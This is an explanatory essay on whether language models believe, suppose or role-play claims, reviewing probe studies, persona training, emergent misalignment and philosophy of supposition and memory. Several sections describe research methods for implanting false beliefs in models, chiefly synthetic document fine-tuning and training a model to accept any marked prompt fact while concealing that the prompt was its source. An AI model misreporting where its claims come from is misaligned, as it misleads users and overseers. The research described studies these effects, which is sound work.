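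This matters for any claim that a model "secretly disbelieves" something, because a low score on a two-way probe may only mean that the model has nothing stored about it. But the third class is narrower than its name suggests. It contains invented names, which a model could recognize by their unfamiliarity alone, and leaves out disputed claims, vague claims and fiction.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added fictional statements. One was "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* and very likely appears in the models' training data. They tested in two ways, on 21 models, how reclassifying such statements, or the wholly invented ones, as true affects a model's judgments of real truths.

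In the internal version, the researchers retrained the probe with the chosen statements labelled as true and counted how many real truths it no longer classed as true. The losses stayed below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicines and 8 per cent for words. In the behavioural version, they showed the model 100 of the chosen statements, then asked whether a real truth was true, false or neither. The losses were much larger. After statements about invented cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the truths about real cities that it had accepted before (51 or 53 per cent, depending on how the names were made up). After statements about cities from fiction, it stopped accepting 27 per cent, or 17 per cent if the statements were all correct within their stories.

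The two numbers measure different things, so together they don't show that models hold firm beliefs inside and abandon them under mild pressure. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model, so the small losses show only that real truths lie in a region that a slightly different boundary still encloses. And a hundred lines about places like Staakess may make "neither" a more natural next answer. The difference between invention and fiction is more interesting, because both sets of statements are untrue of the real world but only the invented set is unfamiliar to the model. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, though they accept that they can't separate familiarity from everything that goes with it.

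### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues ran the most direct test of the role-play view, measuring whether a model's internal truth scores change when it takes on a character. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it 15 personas, of which ten were historical people, such as Darwin, and five were general types from particular periods.

For each persona they wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. Darwin's included the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a rise in the scores of only one set can't be explained by the model becoming worse at telling true from false in general.

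The researchers induced a character in four ways:

- a written instruction that described the person, the period and the limits of their knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, placed in the context without the person's name;
- *persona fine-tuning* on 300 questions answered in character;
- *character training*, a longer procedure that starts from a written description of the person's voice and outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains it further on the character's reflections about itself.

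For comparison, the researchers added a fifth treatment, *emergent misalignment*. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. This treatment doesn't produce a Darwin persona, so they tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities.

The model played the role reliably, identifying itself as the character every time under the written instruction and 98.4 per cent of the time after persona fine-tuning. To compare the trained models, the researchers scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, they inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

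| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but stopped defending the aether at the first objection. It often did this in character, so it had not simply dropped the role. It was much firmer about Darwin's true beliefs, which it defended 64.9 per cent of the time. This is what one would expect if the model were playing a part and its own information still limited how it played it. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that every assertion is equally a performance.

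Emergent misalignment changed the model more deeply than role-play did. The same model stood by its falsehoods more often than by ordinary truths (56 against 35 per cent), although only 6 per cent of its answers to open questions were misaligned. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world. They also trained models to play characters, using the same method and amount of data as for the misaligned models. These models still changed less, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

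I would not put much weight on the exact order in the table, though.

The misaligned models were tested on different statements from the others. Their 56 per cent covers falsehoods of all 13 kinds tested, while the 0.28 covers only falsehoods about historical evils. The character-trained models score between the other two groups on the probe but stand by their claims more often than either. Their probe score of 0.124 is the least secure of the three, because the study also gives it as a result from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text could not distinguish true from false statements in chat format.

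### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues sum up their results on prompting and persona fine-tuning by saying that role-play is shallow. One of their own measurements complicates this. When the model takes on a character, the probe's scores for false statements generally fall, but they fall less for the falsehoods that the character would have believed. The *protection gap* is the difference between the two changes:

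gap = (change for falsehoods the character believed) − (change for matched falsehoods)

If role-play affected only the model's words, the gap would be about zero. It was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the written instruction, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for the biographical examples. For the instruction and persona fine-tuning, it was positive in all 15 personas. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the internal scores of Darwin's errors and leaves comparable errors less protected.

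These gaps are not on the 0-to-1 scale, and they look larger than they are. The protected falsehoods still score close to the matched ones and outside the range of true statements. On the calibrated scale, with a new probe for each trained model, the gap is 0.201 for character training and close to zero (−0.029) for persona fine-tuning. The effect is small enough to be called "shallow", but a role still affects more than the model's choice of words.

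The gap may mean that some of the character's outlook is affecting what the model treats as true, which would be a small failure of quarantine. Or the probe may partly respond to truth within the story, much as the child at the tea party is correct, within the game, to call the upturned cup empty. To check whether their probe was merely detecting what the character would say, the researchers trained another probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the matched ones. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation but doesn't rule out every version.

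The results also call for caution because the believed falsehoods scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before the model was given a persona. Their average score after persona fine-tuning was 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38. Claims like the aether sound plausible, and many educated people once made them. A probe that places them more than a third of the way from false to true is probably responding in part to plausibility or past opinion.

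The probe's scores agree somewhat with behaviour. A claim scoring one standard deviation above the average had about a 27 per cent chance of surviving the challenge, compared with 7 per cent for a claim one standard deviation below. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it appeared in 14 of the 15 personas.

### Implanted facts and belief depth

Role-play studies examine whether a model believes what it says in character. Slocum and colleagues instead tried to make a model believe something false, then measured how well they had succeeded. Their measure, *belief depth*, has three parts: how far the model uses the claim in new reasoning, whether it keeps to the claim under scrutiny and challenge, and whether it represents the claim internally as it does known facts.

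One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the model applied the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. To test how firmly it held to the claim, they told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

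The researchers compared three methods of implanting a claim in a model. Stating the claim persuasively in the prompt got the model to use it, but the model tended to abandon it when challenged. Editing the weights directly, by linking a subject such as cake-baking to a new object, mostly failed to produce anything coherent. The successful method was *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The researchers generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained the model on the combined set.

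The model mostly kept to the resulting claims. It wrote them into its code, defended them against its opponent and cited supporting details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case the model acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a cube law of gravity, were brittle. More modest falsehoods, such as a golfer's decision about which tour to join or the chemistry of Roman concrete, were much sturdier. The internal evidence followed a similar pattern. Standard truth probes classified most implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained a more demanding probe to detect implanted falsehoods. It detected most of them, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

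When a probe flags a claim as false, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The researchers analysed the demanding probe and found that it relied partly on signs of hypothetical scenarios and partly on how normal a text seemed. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, which may have helped the probe detect them. The standard probes also classified as true most claims that came only from a prompt, even though the model dropped those claims when challenged. A truth probe's result is therefore weak evidence of belief unless the model's behaviour supports it.

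The behavioural tests also have a weakness. Belief is supposed to give way to evidence, and Van Leeuwen makes this one of its marks, but a claim scores higher on belief depth when the model resists arguments against it. A model that keeps asserting the 450°F claim through four rounds of sound criticism scores highly, when a good believer might have changed its mind. The measure makes most sense as a way to compare how entrenched an implanted claim is with how entrenched the model's genuine knowledge is. It doesn't show whether either responds to evidence as it should.

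### Labelling a falsehood and pretending it

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. When asked directly, the model could recognize from such a notice that the document was untrustworthy, but training on the documents still implanted the claims. The warnings weakened only the most outrageous claims and had little or no effect on the rest.

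Telling the model to pretend did work. The researchers trained it on conversations in which it repeatedly stated the false facts, under an instruction saying that the facts were false and that it must pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers. But when they put the instruction to pretend above ordinary documents instead of conversations, some of the more plausible false claims still appeared in its answers.

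They suspect that an instruction to pretend confines the effects of training to a part of the model that handles role-play, sparing the part that produces its usual answers. Nobody has yet traced this inside the weights. If they are right, a model can have something like quarantine during training, triggered by pretending rather than by the information that a claim is false. Shanahan could still describe the outcome as two characters, one who says 450°F and one who says 350°F. But the model says 350°F whenever it has not been assigned a role, and it uses the same information when it writes code for an oven.

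## Supposing something without believing it

A detective can suppose that the back door was locked without believing it or picturing a door. He uses the claim as a premise, works out how a burglar could have got in, and drops it once he has his answer. He reasons from it as he would from a belief, but he isn't committed to its being true.

### Supposing and imagining

Some claims are easy to suppose but hard to imagine. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, a story's narrator states that a woman named Giselda did the right thing when she killed her baby, because the baby was a girl. Readers who accept flying cars and talking mice in fiction resist this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, they tend to take the sentence as the narrator's opinion, not as something true in the story. But the same readers can suppose that the killing was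 right, perhaps to refute the claim by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. Kind, in *Why We Need Imagination*, quotes a case without moral content from Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan, who find it hard to imagine that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker is the smallest prime number but have no trouble supposing it.

Walton thinks that readers *cannot* imagine Giselda's act being right, because whether an act is right depends on what the person did, and readers can't conceive of that dependence being different. Gendler thinks that readers *will not* imagine it, because they suspect that the author wants them to adopt the attitude in real life too. Supposing avoids both problems, because people can suppose a premise without working out what it would be like for it to be true, and they normally use the premise only within the argument.

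*On the Epistemic Value of Imagining, Supposing and Conceiving* (Balcerak Jackson, 2016) also distinguishes imagining from supposing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, imagining involves simulating other perspectives and experiences, while supposing involves only accepting a proposition and reasoning through its implications. A mathematician can suppose that an abstract formula holds, to see what follows, without imagining anything in the ordinary sense.

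Kind adds that imagining is a skill that varies between people and improves with practice, whereas it's hard to see what practising supposition would involve. She is right about adopting a premise, but Arcangeli, in *Book Symposium*, lists as one feature of supposition that a person who has supposed something must then stick to it as if it were true. Both people and language models vary in how well they do this.

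Arcangeli concludes that supposition is a special type of imagination. She holds that each type of imagination re-creates some other mental state, and that supposition re-creates a form of acceptance, while ordinary make-believe re-creates belief. Kind replies that if imagining is by nature a skill and supposing is not, supposing can't be a type of imagining. Much of this dispute depends on how broadly one uses the word "imagination". The features an experimenter can test are two that Arcangeli lists as fairly uncontroversial: people can suppose what they please, whatever the truth is, and they draw inferences from suppositions much as they do from beliefs.

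### Supposing and accepting

Acceptance is treating something as true for a particular task or context, whether or not one believes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise, and belief as a disposition to feel that the claim is true. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and build her case on that premise, while doubting it herself.

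Michael Bratman emphasized that what a person accepts can change with the context while his confidence stays the same. Suppose a man thinks his chair and his tall ladder are equally likely to be sound. He takes it for granted that the chair is sound and sits down, but he checks the ladder before climbing it because a fall would be much worse.

The lawyer acts on what she accepts when she calls witnesses and advises her client. The detective only reasons from what he supposes, and he won't write in his report that the door was locked. But the boundary is not firm, because if he plans a week of interviews around the locked door, he has started to accept it. Stalnaker used "acceptance" for a family of attitudes that includes belief, presumption and assumption for the sake of argument, so in his terms the detective accepts the premise from the start. Arcangeli distinguishes *doxastic* acceptance,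 which is close to belief, from *pragmatic* acceptance, which has most of the features of supposition.

### Discharging an assumption

Logicians have a strict procedure for giving up a premise. Imagine the detective has established that anyone who came in through the back door had a key, because nobody forced the door, and that everyone with a key knew the alarm code. He can then reason as follows.

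1. If the burglar came through the back door, he had a key. (established)
2. If he had a key, he knew the alarm code. (established)
3. The burglar came through the back door. (supposed)
4. He had a key. (from 1 and 3)
5. He knew the alarm code. (from 2 and 4)
6. If the burglar came through the back door, he knew the alarm code. (from 3–5, discharging 3)

Lines 4 and 5 hold only under the supposition. Line 6 does not depend on it, so the detective can assert line 6 even if he is sure that the burglar used a window. In symbols, if B follows from the established premises Γ together with A, then "if A then B" follows from Γ alone:

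if Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A → B

Once he has taken this step, he may no longer use lines 3 to 5. He gains one new belief from the supposition, a conditional that is only as secure as lines 1 and 2. If he also knows, because the alarm rang, that the burglar did not know the code, then line 5 contradicts this. He can then reject the supposition and conclude that the burglar did not come through the back door.

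Supposing something without believing it requires a person to keep two sets of claims apart while reasoning, which is harder than it looks. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle. Someone supposes that it is raining and that she does not accept that it is raining. These suppositions are consistent, because people often fail to notice the weather. But if supposing something means coming to accept it, she now accepts both that she accepts that it is raining and that she does not. The proposed remedy is a kind of "compartmentalization" that keeps the two claims separate within a single train of thought, so that they don't cause trouble.

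A language model has no built-in step for discharging a premise. It may write all six lines correctly, but lines 3 to 5 stay in its context, and anything it writes later can depend on them. Some older programs record which assumptions each conclusion rests on, but a language model has to infer this from the wording.

### Two ways to suppose the same thing

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested how people decide whether to believe a conditional. When two people argue about whether B will happen if A is true, they add A hypothetically to what they know and argue about B on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. It treats "if" as an instruction to suppose A, adjust other beliefs as little as possible, and then judge B.

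But there is more than one way to adjust. Consider a pair of sentences that the philosopher Ernest Adams made famous:

- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot will accept "If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did." Most people reject "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have," because it implies something like a second assassin in waiting. To judge either sentence, the listener supposes that Oswald is not the killer. For the first, she keeps her evidence, including the fact that Kennedy is dead, and asks who else could be responsible. For the second, she imagines Dallas in 1963 without Oswald's act and works out what would have happened next.

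These two methods of supposing have different mathematics. Suppose a historian gives a probability of 0.94 that Oswald killed Kennedy, 0.05 that someone else did and 0.01 that nobody did (perhaps the death was an elaborate hoax). For the *did not* sentence, she *conditions*. She sets Oswald's probability to zero and scales up the other two, in proportion, until they add up to 1:

P(someone else | not Oswald) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

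For the *had not* sentence, she can use a method that David Lewis called *imaging*. She moves the whole probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false to the most similar possibility in which it is true. The most similar possibility in which Oswald didn't shoot is presumably one in which nobody killed Kennedy that day, so she moves the whole 0.94 to "nobody".

| Who killed Kennedy | Before supposing | Conditioning ("did not") | Imaging ("had not") |
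|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Nobody | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

Unlike conditioning, imaging depends on a judgment about which possibilities are most similar. A historian who thinks there was a 10 per cent chance that Oswald had an accomplice ready to shoot would move a tenth of the 0.94 to "someone else", raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.144.

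With either method, the historian's actual probability for Oswald is still 0.94 afterwards. An experimenter who tells a model to reason from a false premise should decide which kind of supposing she wants, because the correct answer can be 0.83 under one kind and 0.05 under the other.

### Reasoning from premises a model holds false

Quarantine can also fail in the opposite direction, when a belief interferes with a supposition. Take the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly". It is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but people tend to reject it because penguins can't fly. They also tend to accept "All roses need water; all flowers need water; so all roses are flowers", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, and Jonathan Evans and colleagues published the classic experiments on it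 in 1983.

Language models have the same bias. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), which introduces Japanese test arguments whose conclusions conflict with common belief, cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed and often misjudged arguments when the two conflicted. It suggests that fine-tuning on human preferences may reinforce the bias, since people like answers that agree with their beliefs.

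*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models. Twelve did better when the logically correct verdict was also the intuitive one. The advantage averaged 10.81 percentage points, but it was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 among the weaker ones. Average performance fell by 3.57 points when the models were shown a few worked examples.

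The strongest models of late 2025 had almost none of this bias, so it is not an unavoidable result of next-token prediction. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause of the bias in the models' internal representations. If a model represents "valid" and "plausible" in much the same way, it could misjudge the penguin argument even though it has learned the rules of logic.

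Judging validity is also a limited test of supposing. A model can approve the penguin argument by recognizing its form, as a student can when letters replace the words, without treating "all birds can fly" as true even for the sake of argument. Supposing it properly would mean using it to reach other conclusions, such as how high a fence a zoo's penguin enclosure would need.

### False facts in the prompt

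Slocum and colleagues found that a model will use a false claim from its prompt but tends to drop it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make models keep such claims under challenge. Synthetic document fine-tuning can already implant a claim firmly, but it needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any false fact placed between two markers labelled "facts" at the top of its prompt.

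Sutradhar and Roger worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They started with a bank of 10,280 false facts. Some were absurd (light travels more slowly than sound in air), some were subtly wrong, and some were invented news from after the model's training data ended. For each fact they used, other models wrote up to 500 articles, textbook passages and similar documents that presented it as true. Sutradhar and Roger then put the fact between markers and trained the model to continue from it with one of these documents. Because each document followed its own fact, the model could learn a general habit of writing as though whatever appeared between the markers were true.

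Their main measure is the *belief rate*. An answer counts only if it relies on the false fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. They test this with facts that were not in the training data. In one example, the false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and they ask the model for a travel itinerary or a rough estimate of the capital's height above sea level.

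Before this training, Qwen3-8B nearly always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact. Its belief rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 facts, and to 0.86 with 10,000 facts. The variety of facts mattered more than the amount of text about each one, since the benefit of extra documents levelled off at around 100 per fact.

The trained model repeated the claims and also drew inferences from them. Given the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and asked how old the company was, it reasoned that it "remembered" this founding date, took the current year to be 2023, and answered 28 years. After Sutradhar and Roger challenged it twice on each claim, it still held the claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. However, it abandoned false claims more often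 than models trained on a single false fact.

Two results limit how far the headline figure generalizes. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the belief rate was lower on false claims from two public datasets, where it rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, it went along with the facts about 90 per cent of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. A more capable model may be better at identifying where a claim came from, although one larger model does not establish a trend.

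### Looking for signs of disbelief

A model could act on a claim and keep quiet about its source while still representing the claim as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. If **h** is the list of activations at some middle layer, the lens computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* · *N*(*J* **h**)

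*J* is a table of numbers that estimates how activations at that layer affect the final layer. *N* is the model's final rescaling step, and *W* is the table it normally uses to turn final activations into token scores. The lens therefore shows which words the model's internal state points towards, whether or not the model later writes them.

The researchers looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and their Chinese equivalents, since Qwen's activations often decode into Chinese. They averaged the counts over the middle layers. Just after the original model read a false fact, the average was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true one. In the model trained on many facts, it was 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the sign of disbelief had almost disappeared.

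This does not show that the model believes the facts, because someone who properly supposes a premise also stops objecting to it. The detective doesn't think "but that's false" at every line of his proof, so counting his objections would not distinguish supposing from believing. The readout can detect a model that accepts a claim while still objecting to it, but if the model has stopped objecting, it can't show whether the model believes the claim or is only supposing it.

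Some of the change may also be a general loss of sensitivity. When the researchers put ordinary false statements in the prompt without the markers, the average fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. In the model trained on many facts, a fact's readout had no measurable relation to whether the model kept to that fact when challenged.

They also checked whether training had damaged the model's ability to separate real things from fictional ones. They asked whether something was real or fictional, started the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

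p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

*Reality separation* is the average p for 24 real things minus the average for 24 matched fictional ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. One set of pairs matched famous fictional things with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. Another used newly invented things that could not have appeared in any model's training data, such as the mineral "orrenite", which was paired with olivine. The prompt contained no false facts during this test.

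| Model | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, inventions | Average p for inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many facts, each given in the prompt | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

Implanting a single falsehood in the usual way made models much more likely to accept that orrenite exists. Training that tied each falsehood to a marked fact had a smaller effect, probably because the model could learn "write as if this is true when it appears here" instead of becoming less strict about what is real. When the researchers trained on the documents alone, without adding ordinary questions that had no fact or an irrelevant one, the false claims also appeared in answers when the markers were absent.

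### When a premise passes for a belief

The belief rate combines relying on a claim with leaving out its source, which are separate in people. A householder who says "the manual gives thirty seconds" names her source but usually believes it too. So the original model's 0.09 does not mean that it rejected 91 per cent of the facts. In a smaller experiment with 80 facts, it relied on the false fact in 30 per cent of its answers, but it both relied on the fact and left out the source in only 8 per cent. After training on 40 other facts, those figures rose to 57 and 32 per cent. Training made the model more likely to rely on the claims and less likely to say where they came from.

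The claim always came from the prompt, and with suitable training settings the model stopped asserting it once the researchers took it out. By Van Leeuwen's tests this is an odd sort of belief, because it guides all kinds of tasks in one conversation and none in the next. It is closer to what the lawyer accepts about her client. But the lawyer can say that she is only accepting it, while the model that "remembered" Apple's founding in 1995 had read the date a few lines earlier. In these models, a premise can function much like a belief without entering the weights, and the model may then misreport where it came from.

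Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model directly not to cite the source. A second model read each answer, including the reasoning, and gave a reward only if the answer relied on the false fact and never attributed it to the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, in some tests to the level of models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it also made the belief rate worse evidence of belief, because a model can earn the reward by learning not to mention the prompt while treating the claim exactly as before. In one failed run, the model almost stopped writing reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

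The lens was not part of the reward, so it offers a partly independent check. But its falsity readout was already close to zero before this stage, so it could hardly fall any further if the belief deepened. The best sign that the lens still measured something is that, after the reward training, the model more often abandoned facts with higher falsity readouts when challenged (a correlation of −0.37).

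## Remembering and imagining

Most people would not say that the model remembered the date of Apple's founding when it read the date in a prompt and repeated it, but philosophers disagree about what remembering requires. According to the causal theory, a person remembers an event only if her own experience of it left a trace that now shapes what she has in mind. According to the simulation theory, remembering is a way of imagining the past and needs no such link. Both theories are about episodic memory in people.

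### The causal theory

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out the classic version in a 1966 paper called *Remembering*. Sutton and Windhorst (2009) go through its three conditions in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. For an event that anyone could have witnessed, they come to this:

1. The person now represents the event with reasonable accuracy.
2. She observed the event.
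3. Her experience of it produced a state in her, or a series of states, that is now at work in producing her representation.

"Representing" is meant broadly, so a person can do it by describing the event, picturing it or painting it.

The third condition excludes lucky matches. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, imagine a man called Roger who goes to a magic show and later has an accident that erases all memory of his past. He starts making up stories about his past, and one happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was there and his story is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because nothing he retained from the show produced the story.

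In one of Martin and Deutscher's cases, a painter remembers something without knowing it. Asked to paint an imaginary scene, he paints a farmyard that he sincerely believes he has invented, but his parents recognize it as a very accurate picture of a place he saw once as a child. Sant'Anna (2021), in *Attitudes and the (dis)continuity between memory and imagination*, points out that the causal theory settles the case simply. The painter is remembering if his childhood experience left a *memory trace*, a stored state carrying information about the farmyard, and that trace produced the scene he painted. Otherwise, he is imagining. On this theory, it makes no difference that he believes he invented the scene, although some philosophers hold that a person must believe he is remembering in order to remember.

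The other case shows why a causal link is not enough. Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray then tells him the whole story, and Kent can describe the first accident accurately again. In Langland-Hassan's version, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Kent later forgets Gray's help and thinks he remembers the accident himself. Every step from the accident to his description is causal, but the chain runs through Gray. Kent has no surviving trace of the accident, unlike the painter, who has a trace but thinks he is inventing. Martin and Deutscher call Kent's case relearning. To exclude it, they require that the state the experience produced must itself be at work when something prompts the person.

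A person can still remember something after being given a very detailed reminder. If Gray's story had brought back something Gray never mentioned, such as the smell of petrol, a memory trace in Kent would have helped produce the recollection after all.

Martin and Deutscher also require a trace to be a "structural analogue" of what the person remembers. Suppose a hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger highly suggestible, and a friend later tells him about the show while he is in that state. The show left something in Roger that helps him accept the story, but all the details come from the friend. The requirement is meant to exclude such cases. Sutton and Windhorst take "structural analogue" to mean only that the trace has at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Most later causal theorists drop the term and require only that the trace represent the event. But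 the idea is useful because it allows for degrees. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, reports the suggestion that people remember something, and don't merely imagine or infer it, only *to the extent* that they retain such an analogue. On this view, a recollection can be partly remembered and partly filled in.

A memory trace can be outside the body. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures who receive factory-made metal boxes at birth and can remember nothing without them. The creatures don't consult the boxes, but while connected to them they remember just as people do, and Martin and Deutscher count this as real remembering. They also imagine a student who inscribes chemistry formulae on his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The causal chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book.

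### The simulation theory

Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory drops the third condition. Michaelian, Perrin and Sant'Anna sum it up in *Continuities and discontinuities between imagination and memory* as the view that remembering is reliably imagining the past. On this view, a person remembers when a properly functioning "episodic construction system" aims to represent an event from her personal past and does so accurately. The system usually draws on information from her experience of that event, but rarely on that alone, and in principle it need not draw on it at all. Michaelian also drops the second condition, holding that a person can remember an event she did not experience, provided she was present for it.

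One reason to take this seriously is that ordinary memories involve a lot of construction. Errors are common, and experimenters can lead people to seem to remember things that never happened. Sutton and Windhorst argue that accurate memories are constructed no less than false ones, and they describe a case that is awkward for the causal theory. A witness sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers it as blue. Someone she trusts tells her it was green, and in time she remembers it as green. Her memory is now more accurate, but its colour did not come from her experience of the crash, so on the causal theory the mistaken memory counts more clearly as a memory than the accurate one.

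The other main evidence is that recalling the past and imagining the future seem to use the same mechanisms. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972 for a store of information about what happened, when and where. By 1985 he was describing it as a kind of mental time travel, closely related to imagining the future. Langland-Hassan lists three findings that support this link: patients with poor memory for their own lives have comparable trouble imagining future scenes, a core network of brain regions is active in both tasks, and children develop both abilities at about the same age.

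None of this shows that remembering can do without a causal link. Remembering and imagining could rely on the same brain regions, and be impaired by the same damage, yet use stored records of the past differently. In *Remembering, Imagining, and Memory Traces*, Langland-Hassan argues that the brain evidence fits equally well with recordings that people replay when they remember and recombine when they imagine the future. Michaelian himself, writing with the discontinuist Denis Perrin, has argued that the empirical findings do not settle the matter.

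Research suggesting that traces change after the brain has stored them is a more serious threat to the causal theory. Langland-Hassan compares two pictures of traces. On the *replay* picture, each trace is a sketchy recording of a single event. On the *prop* picture, traces are like stage scenery that a theatre alters over the years and reuses in many productions. If traces are props, a trace does not determine which event a person is remembering, so Martin and Deutscher's way of telling Kent from a genuine rememberer fails. Langland-Hassan considers it an open empirical question which picture is right.

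### Relearning, running shoes and oatmeal

Kent's case is an obvious problem for the simulation theory. He uses accurate information from a reliable friend to build an accurate picture of his own past, so the theory seems to count him as remembering. Michaelian struggled with the case at first but has since accepted this result, arguing that there is no compelling reason to separate relearning from remembering.

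That is more reasonable than it sounds. Sutton and Windhorst suggest that once Kent believes Gray's story, the belief might draw in images and feelings from elsewhere in his mind until he has what feels like a real recollection. Ordinary memories also draw on general knowledge and on what other people have said. This blurs the boundary but doesn't remove it. In the original case, Kent can say nothing about the accident beyond what Gray has told him, and he clearly lacks something he had before.

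The simulation theory also implies that people can remember events from which they have retained no information. Langland-Hassan supposes that his exercise log shows he exercised 459 days ago. He has had the same running shoes for two years and has tied them hundreds of times, so he can picture himself tying them that day, and the picture will be accurate. According to the theory, he apparently remembers tying them. By the same reasoning, he could remember every shower he has taken and every time he has locked the back door.

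A simulationist can accept this and say that ordinary usage is too strict. Langland-Hassan then asks a harder question. An hour after a trip to the local shop, you can say what you did there. You could picture its aisles long before today, so what explains your getting *today's* visit right? The obvious answer is that you observed it. If the simulationist agrees, then their explanation of accurate remembering includes a causal link to the event. Their definition of remembering still need not include one, since Michaelian can say that stored information usually makes the construction reliable. The example therefore shows that remembering normally depends on a causal link, but not that it must.

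Langland-Hassan describes another case that is hard for both the simulation theory and the replay picture to explain. He made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and can't remember the first time, though he can picture it accurately. If he had never made it again, he would remember it. On the simulation theory, it is unclear why he has forgotten anything. On the replay picture, it is unclear why making more recordings should spoil an old one. Perhaps he has a dozen recordings that he can't tell apart, but then his brain is storing copies that leave him worse off. Perhaps each new recording erases the last, but that would not explain why someone who has watched *The Godfather* fifteen times knows it far better than someone who has seen it once.

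### Whether remembering and imagining differ in kind

*Continuists* hold that remembering the past and imagining the future are the same kind of process directed at different times. *Discontinuists*, such as Perrin, think the two differ in nature. Perrin's version of the causal theory keeps a causal link to the original experience but does without traces that store content. Robins bases the difference on attitude, as in her example of the birthday piano.

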